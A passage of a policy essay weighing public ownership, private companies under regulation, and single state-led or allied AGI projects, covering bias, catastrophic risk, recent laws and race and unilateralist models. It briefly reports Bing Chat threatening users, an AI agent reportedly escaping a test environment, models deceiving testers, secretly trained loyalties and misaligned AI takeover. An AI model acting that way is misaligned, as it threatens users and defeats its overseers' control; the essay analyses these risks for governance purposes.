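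Whether companies will resist often is less clear. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize AI Companies* (2026), complains that technology investors who had attacked the Biden administration's mild and partly voluntary AI policies stayed silent when Trump proposed taking stakes. OpenAI reportedly volunteered a stake. A company that wants the government's favour might adjust its model's political answers without being ordered to. Thierer expects companies to seek the government's favour, which is one reason he rejects partnerships even when the companies propose them.

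His argument is most convincing against a state monopoly or a hidden government veto. It is less convincing against Apertus, because outsiders can examine it and anyone can still use another model. To test the premise that state control produces more political slant, researchers can put the same questions to state-controlled and private models. The results would provide little evidence about catastrophic risk.

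### Many models instead of one

Thierer also argues that multiple models with competing perspectives protect people against concentrated power. Suppose that any developer has a 10% chance of producing a hiring model biased against a certain group. If every employer uses one national model, there is a 10% chance that members of the group face bias everywhere. If five companies supply the models and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five are biased is 1 in 100,000. The average number of biased decisions may be the same, but an applicant who gets an unfair score from one employer has a much better chance of a fair score from the next.

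The mistakes probably aren't independent, because companies train on much of the same text and copy one another's methods. If there is a 5% chance that text they all use makes every model biased, the chance that all five fail is at least 5%, which is 5,000 times as high as it would be if the mistakes were independent. Having five models is still better than having one in this example, but it only roughly halves the risk. Researchers can measure the overlap by giving different companies' models the same CVs and checking whether they mark down the same people.

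The market may not stay diverse either. Many new airlines started after deregulation in 1978, but almost all were gone by 1988. Kahn blamed this partly on the government, which had failed to block a single merger. He also noted that the average route probably still had more competing airlines than under regulation, because the survivors had moved into one another's markets. In AI, even competing developers often rent chips from the same few cloud companies.

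Having more developers can reduce the harm from bias, since a job applicant is better off if even one good model exists. But it can also increase catastrophic risk, because a single bad model may be enough to start a pandemic. If each of five developers has an independent 1% chance of releasing a model that causes a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 4.9%, compared with 1% for a single developer.

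A defender of private development could answer that a lone state project would be more careless, because it would have no competitor to expose its mistakes. Several companies might also build better defences, for example by using their own models to find security holes before attackers do. Both replies are reasonable, but with these numbers the single project would have to be about five times as dangerous as each company before private development was safer. The safety records of state monopolies in other industries give some idea of whether that is plausible.

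### Safety research at the frontier

Anthropic has made a more direct argument for letting private companies build frontier models. Its 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety* argued that some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers therefore need access to such models to study those problems. Building the models takes a great deal of money and scarce talent, which for now are mostly in private companies. By this argument, a government that slows these companies down also slows the study of the risks.

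The first part is plausible. A researcher can't observe how a model deceives its testers if the model isn't capable enough to do it.

A rule that delays the next model still leaves researchers the current one to study, and the delay could help safety research catch up. If a company releases a new frontier model every six months and a problem takes a year to study, the company will be two models further on by the time it understands the problem. Safety depends on how far research has got by the time a dangerous model arrives, so a company that speeds up both the research and the model's arrival may not improve safety at all.

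Academics or government scientists could study a company's model without owning it, if the company let them or a law required it to. Even a company with the best model has reason to do too little safety research.

The companies' best argument is that if American developers slow down and Chinese ones don't, the most capable models may end up with developers who do less safety research or share less of it. The strength of this argument depends on how close the Chinese developers are and whether they would slow down too. A company that can't sell its newest model also has less money for research of any kind.

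Not all AI companies think governments should stay out. *Welcome to the Machine* (Crews 2026), which attacks schemes to control AI, quotes OpenAI's view that avoiding serious harm requires "building new institutions, technical safeguards, and governance frameworks". Someone who accepts Stigler's theory might suspect OpenAI of wanting rules that keep competitors out. That suspicion may be justified, but a company can profit from a rule that also makes people safer.

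*Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that progress and scrutiny are compatible, since the United States can't lead in AI without breakthroughs in understanding, testing and securing frontier models. If so, some government testing could help the companies as well as the public. Relevant evidence would include how long official tests delay releases, whether they find dangers that the developers missed, and how much of the companies' extra revenue goes into safety research.

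## The case for private companies under public rules

Private companies could build AI models while a separate public authority limits what they may do. This middle position rejects both Sanders's plan for public ownership and Thierer's objections to most special rules for AI. Companies would still compete in the way Hayek recommended, but they would no longer decide alone how much risk other people have to bear.

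The central argument, that an owner shouldn't judge its own risks, applies to governments as much as to companies. A state that owned a frontier laboratory would want revenue, military advantage and prestige, and its officials would be tempted to play down dangers that stood in the way. The US Atomic Energy Commission, for example, both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors until Congress split it up in the 1970s. The argument therefore supports an outside regulator for public laboratories too.

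The EU's AI Act partly follows this principle. Its definition of a developer includes public authorities, so a ministry that builds its own software for screening job applicants has to meet the same standards as a company. But the Act exempts AI that serves only military or national security purposes. It also exempts models made solely for scientific research (amended text in Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Apertus probably doesn't qualify for the research exemption, because businesses can use it. The Act provides no outside oversight of secret military models, which might be the most dangerous kind a state could own.

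### What separation fixes

The company in the earlier example can earn 10 from a release and lose at most 100, so it accepts any risk of disaster below 10%, while the best cutoff for society is 0.1%. A regulator that gets none of the profit and cares about all of the harm would use the lower cutoff.

Real regulators would sometimes be stricter than that cutoff and sometimes laxer. Voters often blame officials for approving a disaster but rarely for blocking a useful product, so a regulator might forbid a release even if users would gain an extra 150 from it. A captured regulator would allow releases it should forbid. And a regulator that counts only the 5% of the harm that falls on its own country has a cutoff of 2%, whoever owns the company. Separating the owner from the overseer doesn't solve that last problem, which is a good reason to want international agreements as well as national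 laws.

### How each tool changes a company's choice

Disclosure rules require a company to publish facts about its models, such as how it tested them and what safeguards they have. The rules do not prohibit dangerous releases, so a company could still release a model with a 5% chance of causing a disaster if it disclosed that risk. Few companies would want to, because customers, investors, journalists and courts could react. Disclosure can help with both bias and catastrophic risk if the law requires companies to report on both.

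Without such rules, a company has a reason not to write dangers down, since injured people's lawyers can use its internal memos in court. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proposes making records compulsory and giving courts the power to compare a company's records with those of its competitors. A company with unusually thin safety records would then be in a weaker position if sued. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions the paper surveyed gave courts this power.

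Incident reporting applies the same idea to things that have gone wrong. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but, as Casper and colleagues complain, never published a report on the causes. Other developers might have learned from one, even though the chatbot couldn't hurt anyone directly. Reports of near misses like this are especially valuable for catastrophic risk, because waiting for a real catastrophe would be too late. They are less useful for bias, because nobody can report an unfair score that neither the job applicant nor the employer notices.

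Outside audits are better at finding bias of this kind. An auditor can change the names on thousands of CVs and compare the scores, and New York City already requires bias audits of some hiring software. For catastrophic risk, an auditor might check whether a company is training a model it hasn't declared. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a proposal to send cryptographic puzzles to random chips in a data centre. A chip that doesn't return a solution in time may be running an undeclared training job. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so the company doesn't have to reveal its secrets. But if the company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient.

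Liability directly changes the company's calculation by making it pay for harm afterwards. In the example, higher damages alone would achieve nothing because the company has only 100 to lose, but compulsory insurance could achieve more. If the company had to insure against the full harm of 10,000, a fair premium for a 1% risk would be 100, ten times what it earns, so it wouldn't release the model. Tests that cost 5 and halve the risk would save it 50 in premiums, compared with only 0.5 in expected losses without insurance. But no insurer could pay for a pandemic that killed millions, and if the state guaranteed the insurance, taxpayers would bear the risk again.

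Liability works better for bias than for catastrophic risk, since companies can afford to compensate rejected job applicants. But few applicants find out that bias was the reason they were rejected. If one in fifty wins a lawsuit and receives exactly what she lost, the company pays for 2% of the harm.

In pre-release testing, people outside the company can check a model for both bias and dangerous abilities before the public can use it, but the results may not change the company's decision. If testers estimated a 5% chance of disaster, the company in the example would still go ahead, because its own cutoff is 10%. It would stop only if somebody could force it to, or if it feared the publicity.

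Tests also miss some dangerous models. Suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models and the regulator blocks every model that fails. The risk falls from 1% to 0.2% and society's expected loss falls from 100 to 20, which is still twice the company's gain. Releases like this would be worthwhile only if the test caught more than 90% of dangerous models.

Licensing lets a regulator stop a release, because a company may not sell a model, or perhaps even train it, without approval. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) take three American agencies as possible templates. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and then separately approves its production. The Food and Drug Administration follows a medicine from early research to monitoring after it goes on sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run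 it.

For AI, a regulator could place such checks before training, before a company publishes a model's weights, and before it offers access online. A check before training matters for catastrophic risk because thieves could steal a dangerous model that the company never meant to release, or the model could escape its developers' control during testing. Licensing a general-purpose model is less suited to reducing bias, because the harm depends heavily on how an employer or a bank uses the model. A licence for the finished product, such as hiring software, would fit better.

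### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, published in 2024, is the broadest of the current laws, and it covers bias and catastrophic risk in different chapters. Software for screening job applicants counts as high-risk, so its developers will have to manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and check their training data for biases. General-purpose models have separate rules. If a developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train one, the Act presumes that it poses a "systemic" risk, and the developer must test it for such risks, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

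The EU's rules on catastrophic risk are taking effect well before its rules on bias. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the EU has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. The rules for hiring software were also due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Until then, a job applicant who gets an unfair score has to rely on older laws against discrimination. Rules for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices will follow in August 2028.

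The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, recounts that the European Commission asked two standards organisations for them in May 2023. The organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. The Commission hasn't requested standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code doesn't give them the legal presumption of compliance that a standard would.

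The amendments may still help with bias because they widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect it (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). A developer who doesn't know applicants' ethnicity can hardly check whether its software treats ethnic groups differently, though collecting such data creates a privacy risk. But in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time.

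### California, New York and Washington

The two main American laws on frontier models are state laws that focus on catastrophic risk and contain almost nothing on bias. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

| | EU rules for the most powerful models | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
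|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Threshold | 10²⁵ training calculations | 10²⁶, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million | 10²⁶ and revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Test for systemic risks, reduce them and secure the model | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report on each new model | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
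| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million, 600 times the maximum for one violation of California's SB 53. The California law probably depends more on publicity and on its protection for employees who report dangers than on the fear of fines.

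Both states rejected stricter versions. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, arguing that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires companies to produce such evidence. New York's legislature passed a bill that forbade releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after lawmakers agreed to drop that ban and move closer to California's text. Under either law, a company can release a risky model as long as it publishes its safety framework and follows it.

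Republicans in Washington have tried to override state AI laws. Their first big attempt, a ten-year ban on enforcing them, failed in July 2025 when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order's success depends on judges and Congress. In the order, the White House singled out a Colorado law intended to prevent algorithmic discrimination, arguing that it might introduce bias by forcing models to give false answers.

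A single national law could be as strict as the state laws or stricter, but the administration doesn't seem to want licensing. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that Trump's June 2026 order on pre-release review, by its own terms, can't be read as authority for "mandatory governmental licensing". Mark and Scher think American courts would probably accept a licensing scheme, because constitutional protection of speech is unlikely to cover model weights. They add that Congress would have to pass a new law to create such a scheme.

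### Limits on capability

In late November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, may become relative to people. Under their proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, labs would agree on a series of thresholds and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The thresholds could rise as safety methods improved.

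OpenAI favours measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each step, assigns a probability p to the word or word fragment that comes next. The average of −ln p over the passage is called the loss, and perplexity is e raised to the loss. If the model gives the right word a probability of one quarter every time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower scores, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity. All the labs would have to use the same text, since a nursery rhyme is easier to predict than a physics paper.

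A commenter from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, thought perplexity was a better basis for limits than compute, because much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the comment in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* and agrees that perplexity is a good candidate for one such measure.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he had doubts about this one. Loss describes a model after the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, developers teach it to solve scientific problems, write code and act as an assistant. Loss therefore misses much of what makes a model capable,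 and a lab that had reached the limit could keep making its models more capable in the second stage. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, but thinks a limit based on it would need other measures to make up for its drawbacks.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate of how much this matters. Ivanov studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general index of capabilities rose about 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). If the most advanced private models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The limit would not reduce bias, because a model that predicts text badly can be just as prejudiced as one that predicts it well.

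A larger weakness is that the plan has no overseer. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post doesn't name a first limit, a body to check that labs comply or a penalty for those that don't. Unless governments fill those gaps, the labs would keep judging their own risks. Still, OpenAI says that after an AI agent broke out of a closed test environment in September, the company paused work on its strongest models, at "a real competitive cost". If so, a company will sometimes stop voluntarily, but it has good reason to want a rule that makes its competitors stop too.

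### The Manchester Compact

On the day that OpenAI published its post, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

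- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third guardrails would make disclosure, incident reporting and outside audits international norms. The third would also provide the outside check that OpenAI's plan lacks. UK AISI, the British state body that tests advanced AI, is due to publish details of new standards for G20 members to discuss. Bias isn't on the list, except perhaps as part of the general aim that AI should do good.

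An international agreement could help with the harm that national regulators ignore. If a group of governments counted two-thirds of the harm in the example, their cutoff would be 0.15%, far stricter than the 2% cutoff of a country that counts only its own share. The G20 includes the United States and China, where companies train most frontier models. But G20 agreements aren't normally binding, and a government that expects a military advantage from AI may sign one and ignore it.

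Britain also has no dedicated AI law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek an international agreement before legislating, although members of Parliament have pressed for stronger domestic oversight. Burnham might persuade other countries more easily if British law already required what he is asking of them.

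### Expertise, speed and the threat to leave

Critics doubt that regulators know enough to judge frontier models, since companies pay more and know their own systems best. A regulator can reduce this disadvantage by making the company prove its case. Belfield suggests that developers, like operators of nuclear power plants, submit a "safety case", which for a developer would be a structured argument that a planned training run is acceptably safe. Officials would then have to find flaws in the argument, which is easier than building one but still takes skill.

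The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that UK AISI warned in November that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. This undermines a company's assurances at least as much as a regulator's. If neither can show that a model is safe, a licensing authority can refuse permission, while an unregulated company may release the model anyway.

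Rules also go out of date quickly. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's and New York's. If training became three times as efficient every year, then in two years a developer could match a model that now takes 10²⁶ calculations with about a ninth as many, and escape both state laws. Agencies can adjust a threshold faster than a legislature can, but Mark and Scher fear that even ordinary agency procedure is too slow for AI. The EU left the details to standards bodies and had to postpone its rules when those details came late. A duty to report incidents stays useful longer than a list of forbidden abilities, because regulators don't have to predict what the next model can do.

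A company that dislikes a country's rules might move. Moving doesn't help much against the AI Act, which covers anyone who sells in the EU, though the company can keep its best models off the European market. Belfield proposes making access to advanced chips conditional on compliance. Many steps in making these chips depend on only one to three companies, so a developer would have trouble finding another supplier. The threat of losing access would weaken if China learned to make equally good chips, or if developers found ways to train frontier models on fewer of them.

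### Acting before the evidence is in

Opponents of new rules often say that governments should wait for evidence of harm, as Newsom did when he vetoed SB 1047. Their caution is reasonable, because a mistaken ban can deprive people of a useful product. But a good record may be weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth, as Casper and colleagues recall. Even if each flight had had a 10% chance of disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row would have been 39%.

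Casper and colleagues answer by distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Ignorance about AI's risks can justify delaying substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because they produce the missing evidence. The paper lists 15 process measures, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025, the EU had nine of them fully in place and the US federal government had one.

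Companies may object that the paperwork is a burden and will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work. That holds for OpenAI or Google but less for a small newcomer, which is why SB 53 places most of its duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. Casper and colleagues also argue, convincingly, that stricter rules would follow only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers.

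Public rules for private companies work well for bias, because regulators can collect data on thousands of hiring decisions, correct the software and compensate the people it treated unfairly. For catastrophic risk, process rules may produce only indirect evidence, such as near misses and worrying test results. Lawmakers would have to decide in advance which of these would justify stopping a release. Otherwise, reports could accumulate without anyone acting on them until a disaster happened.

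## The case for a single state-led project, and the danger of concentrated power

A regulator that oversees several frontier companies has to catch every dangerous release while those companies race each other. Some people would rather put the most capable systems in a single project led by one government or several. Such a project would have no domestic competitor. Fewer people could release a dangerous model on their own judgement, and security staff would have one set of model weights to protect instead of several.

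Most of these proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any economically useful task as well as a person and more cheaply. People often call the American version a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Critics fear that whoever ran it could become too powerful for voters, courts or other countries to restrain.

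### Why racing makes developers careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of how much safety the losing teams chose.

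A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its hostility toward that team. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers losing to the other team as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two fully hostile teams (μ = 1) both start with a safety level of 0.9, and neither knows how capable either of them is. If one team drops to 0.89, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.9, so it gains about 0.009. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of 0.01, for a loss of 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams keep cutting safety until they reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005. Half of these races end in disaster, and each team is half as well off as it would be if both had taken full precautions.

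Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full hostility (e = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, half hostility (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, full hostility | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, half hostility | 60% | 72% | 67% |

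In this model, more teams and more hostility both raise the risk. More surprisingly, the risk also rises when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to compensate by taking risks, and a leader that knows a competitor is close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead. This complicates the case for having developers publish how capable their AI systems are. But the model gives teams no way to prove that they are being careful, and such proof might let others slow down too.

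The risk falls as μ rises, meaning that skill matters more relative to corner-cutting. If μ were 2, the two hostile teams in the worked example would take full precautions. Adding teams can also lower the risk if μ is high and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 6 and hostility at one half, the risk is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because the best of five teams is less likely to be a weak one that skimped on precautions.

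The table supports a merger only if the merger doesn't make the remaining competitors much more hostile. Suppose a merger reduced five teams to two, one American and one Chinese, but raised hostility from half to full. The risk would fall from 60% to 50% if nobody knew any team's capability, but would stay at 67% if everyone knew every team's capability.

The model assumes that developers would lose everything they care about in a disaster. The company in the earlier example had only 100 to lose out of 10,000, so it would be more reckless than the model predicts. In the model, a lone team takes every precaution because it has nothing to gain from haste. A real state project might be less careful, because it could have a deadline, a budget to defend and a president who wants a success before the next election.

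### When one mistaken developer is enough

Having many developers can be dangerous even without competition. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that when any member of a group can act alone, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic, and that person is often wrong. This can happen even if everyone cares only about the common good. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, released some, thinking a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

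Suppose a model is too dangerous to release, and each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so at least one releases it 41% of the time. If they voted and obeyed the majority, they would release it only if at least three were wrong, which happens 0.9% of the time.

As with biased hiring models, the mistakes probably aren't fully independent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a flaw in a shared test causes all five developers to misjudge the model, and that each developer still errs 10% of the time overall. The chance that at least one releases the model falls to about 28%, because the mistakes tend to coincide, but the chance that a majority vote is wrong rises to about 5%. If the mistakes always coincided, both figures would be 10%, and a vote would be no better than one developer's opinion.

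A single project whose director decides alone also has a 10% chance of error in this example, which is much better than 41% but much worse than a vote among independent judges. The curse is therefore a better argument for shared decisions than for shared ownership. A licensing authority could also prevent a lone developer from going ahead. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of American microbiologists, who agreed in 1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The following year they settled on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, without merging their laboratories.

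Some people who act alone do a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. One critic titled a reply *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that they needed more mavericks. The case for caution is stronger for frontier models than for leaks or scientific ideas in general, because a developer that mistakenly withholds a model can still release it later but can't take back weights it has published.

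Too many vetoes cause the opposite problem. If a safe and useful model needed the approval of all five developers, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, at least one would block it 41% of the time.

### What one Western project would change

In the Forethought research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare one Western project with several. To create a single project, the US government would have to merge the existing ones or shut down all but the leader. Hadshar and Davidson expect this to reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much, since regulation could also reduce it. They add that competition can improve safety when companies look for faults in one another's models or publish safety research to appear more responsible.

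A single state-led project could lengthen or shorten the United States' lead over China. If the government pooled Western companies' chips, the lead might grow, and a developer that is a year ahead can spend six months on safety and still be ahead. But China might pool its own chips, possibly faster. The American project might also lose time to bureaucracy, or to a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips. And if a president had justified the project as a way to beat China, stopping for six months would be politically difficult even with a comfortable lead.

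A single project would probably be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. But it would also be a more tempting target, and a very large project would have more employees for spies to recruit. Hadshar and Davidson therefore expect centralisation to protect model weights more from terrorists than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would try harder.

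A government could also protect several companies without merging them. The research organisation RAND defines five levels of security, and according to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 met even the third, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Defending against a hostile state requires the fourth or fifth level, which can mean windowless rooms, a ban on personal phones and investigations of employees' finances and sex lives. A company that did this alone would lose staff to its competitors, so Belfield expects companies to do it only if the government requires it of all of them and helps them.

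Hadshar and Davidson see concentrated power as the greatest danger of a single project. Such a project would have more chips, money and talent than any one of several competing projects. It wouldn't need to sell its best models to keep up with competitors, so it could reserve them for itself and the government. The project and the government would also grow closer, because the president can't work closely with five companies but could with one. Having several projects would leave more than one centre of power outside the government.

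In the worst case, a small group could use the project to seize permanent control. They could, for example, train secret loyalties into a model, so that it appeared to serve everyone while working for a president or chief executive. Competing developers would have the expertise and a motive to expose this, but if the project were a secret monopoly, hardly anyone outside it would be able to. Even Harry Truman, as vice president, did not know about the Manhattan Project until after Franklin Roosevelt's death.

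A secret loyalty would be an extreme form of political bias. Milder forms would also be easier to hide in a monopoly, because users would have no equally capable model to compare its answers with. A single project could reduce bias if its managers cared about doing so, but neither the race model nor the unilateralist's curse gives any reason to expect they would.

The project's founders could write rules against all this, such as requiring it to sell access to outsiders, forbidding it to lobby politicians and letting auditors see its work. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would survive once the project had enormous power. Without competitors, the project wouldn't need to sell good models to stay in business, so it would have to share them only as long as someone could force it to.

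They conclude that centralisation is probably harmful on balance, but they are very unsure. They think that how well either arrangement is designed matters more than whether there is one project or several, and that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good.

### More projects, more chances of a misaligned system

A misaligned AI system pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. Critics of Hadshar and Davidson's conclusion compare each new project to a draw from an urn that contains a few deadly balls, so more projects mean more danger even if none of them is racing. The risk of dictatorship also matters less in this argument, because if nobody can control a system, it makes little difference who owns it.

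How convincing this is depends on how likely people think an AI takeover is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a misaligned AI taking over is 10% with several projects and 7% with one. If humans stay in control, the chance of a lasting dictatorship is 2% with several projects and 8% with one. The chance of either disaster is then 11.8% with several projects and 14.4% with one, so centralising is the worse choice. Now suppose the takeover risk is 40% with several projects, and a single project would reduce it by the same proportion, to 28%. The totals become 41.2% with several projects and 33.8% with one, so centralising is the better choice.

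Hadshar and Davidson put the risk from misalignment below 10%, and they acknowledge that they haven't modelled the trade-off. They would also dispute that a single project reduces the risk by three-tenths, because they expect China to speed up in response. The urn argument is also weaker if well-behaved systems can contain a bad one, or if all developers use the same flawed methods and so would make the same mistake. The argument is still a serious objection to Hadshar and Davidson's conclusion, and people who expect misaligned AI to be the main danger have good reason to want fewer projects.

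### Sharing control with allies

A government could try to get the benefits of a single project without giving one country all the power. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes a precedent. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded Intelsat to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions needed another 12.5%, which it couldn't get without some European support. Intelsat reached every inhabited region in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. A new agreement in 1973 capped the American share at 40%.

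William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, proposes an "Intelsat for AGI" in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to build the models. Other countries could join. Those that stayed out but didn't train their own frontier models would get a share of the profits, limited access to the models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty.

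The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle everyday matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. This rule could limit political bias as well as catastrophic risk, since the allies could refuse a model trained to favour one country or leader.

The voting rule would not always restrain the United States, though. The other founders would together hold 15% of the shares, countries in good standing would get 10%, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Companies could buy those shares but couldn't vote them. If companies bought all 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5%, which is just over two-thirds. Only the separate requirement for the founders' agreement would then restrain it, and MacAskill's draft treaty omits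 that requirement.

MacAskill also proposes safeguards beyond voting. The project would split the encrypted weights among the founders, so that using them would require the consent of two-thirds. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and every founder would have access to a kill switch for the data centres, in case the Americans tried to take over. But if each of the eight allies could use the switch alone, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the Americans were cheating, there would be a 57% chance that at least one would shut the project down by mistake. Requiring several countries to act together would make this much less likely.

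These safeguards matter because the first AGI project might become unusually powerful. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AI began to improve itself very quickly, the project could gain such a large lead that it would in effect govern the world. MacAskill therefore wants an interim agreement, as Intelsat had, which members would replace within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The precedent is encouraging because the United States gave up part of its control over satellites, but it would probably be much less willing to give up control over a system that could decide wars.

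MacAskill has become less sure of the plan. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of his proposal, he says he now thinks it more likely that progress will be gradual and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve alignment.

Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies that would leave even more power in Washington. His model is the F-35 fighter jet, which the United States developed with Lockheed Martin and several allied governments, though the programme is notorious for delays and overspending. He uses his own judgement to rank private, national and allied projects. The allied project comes first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, low hostility and resistance to misuse, but last for feasibility, where private companies come first. The national project comes first for security.

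The US government would consult the allies before deciding, but they would have no formal vote. Their threat to leave would carry some weight because the United States needs Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese factories and British and Canadian researchers. But their influence would be greatest before the project succeeded. Once the United States had AGI and enough chips to run it, an ally that left might hurt mainly itself. Splitting the weights, as MacAskill proposes, would protect the allies better then, if the Americans hadn't kept a secret copy.

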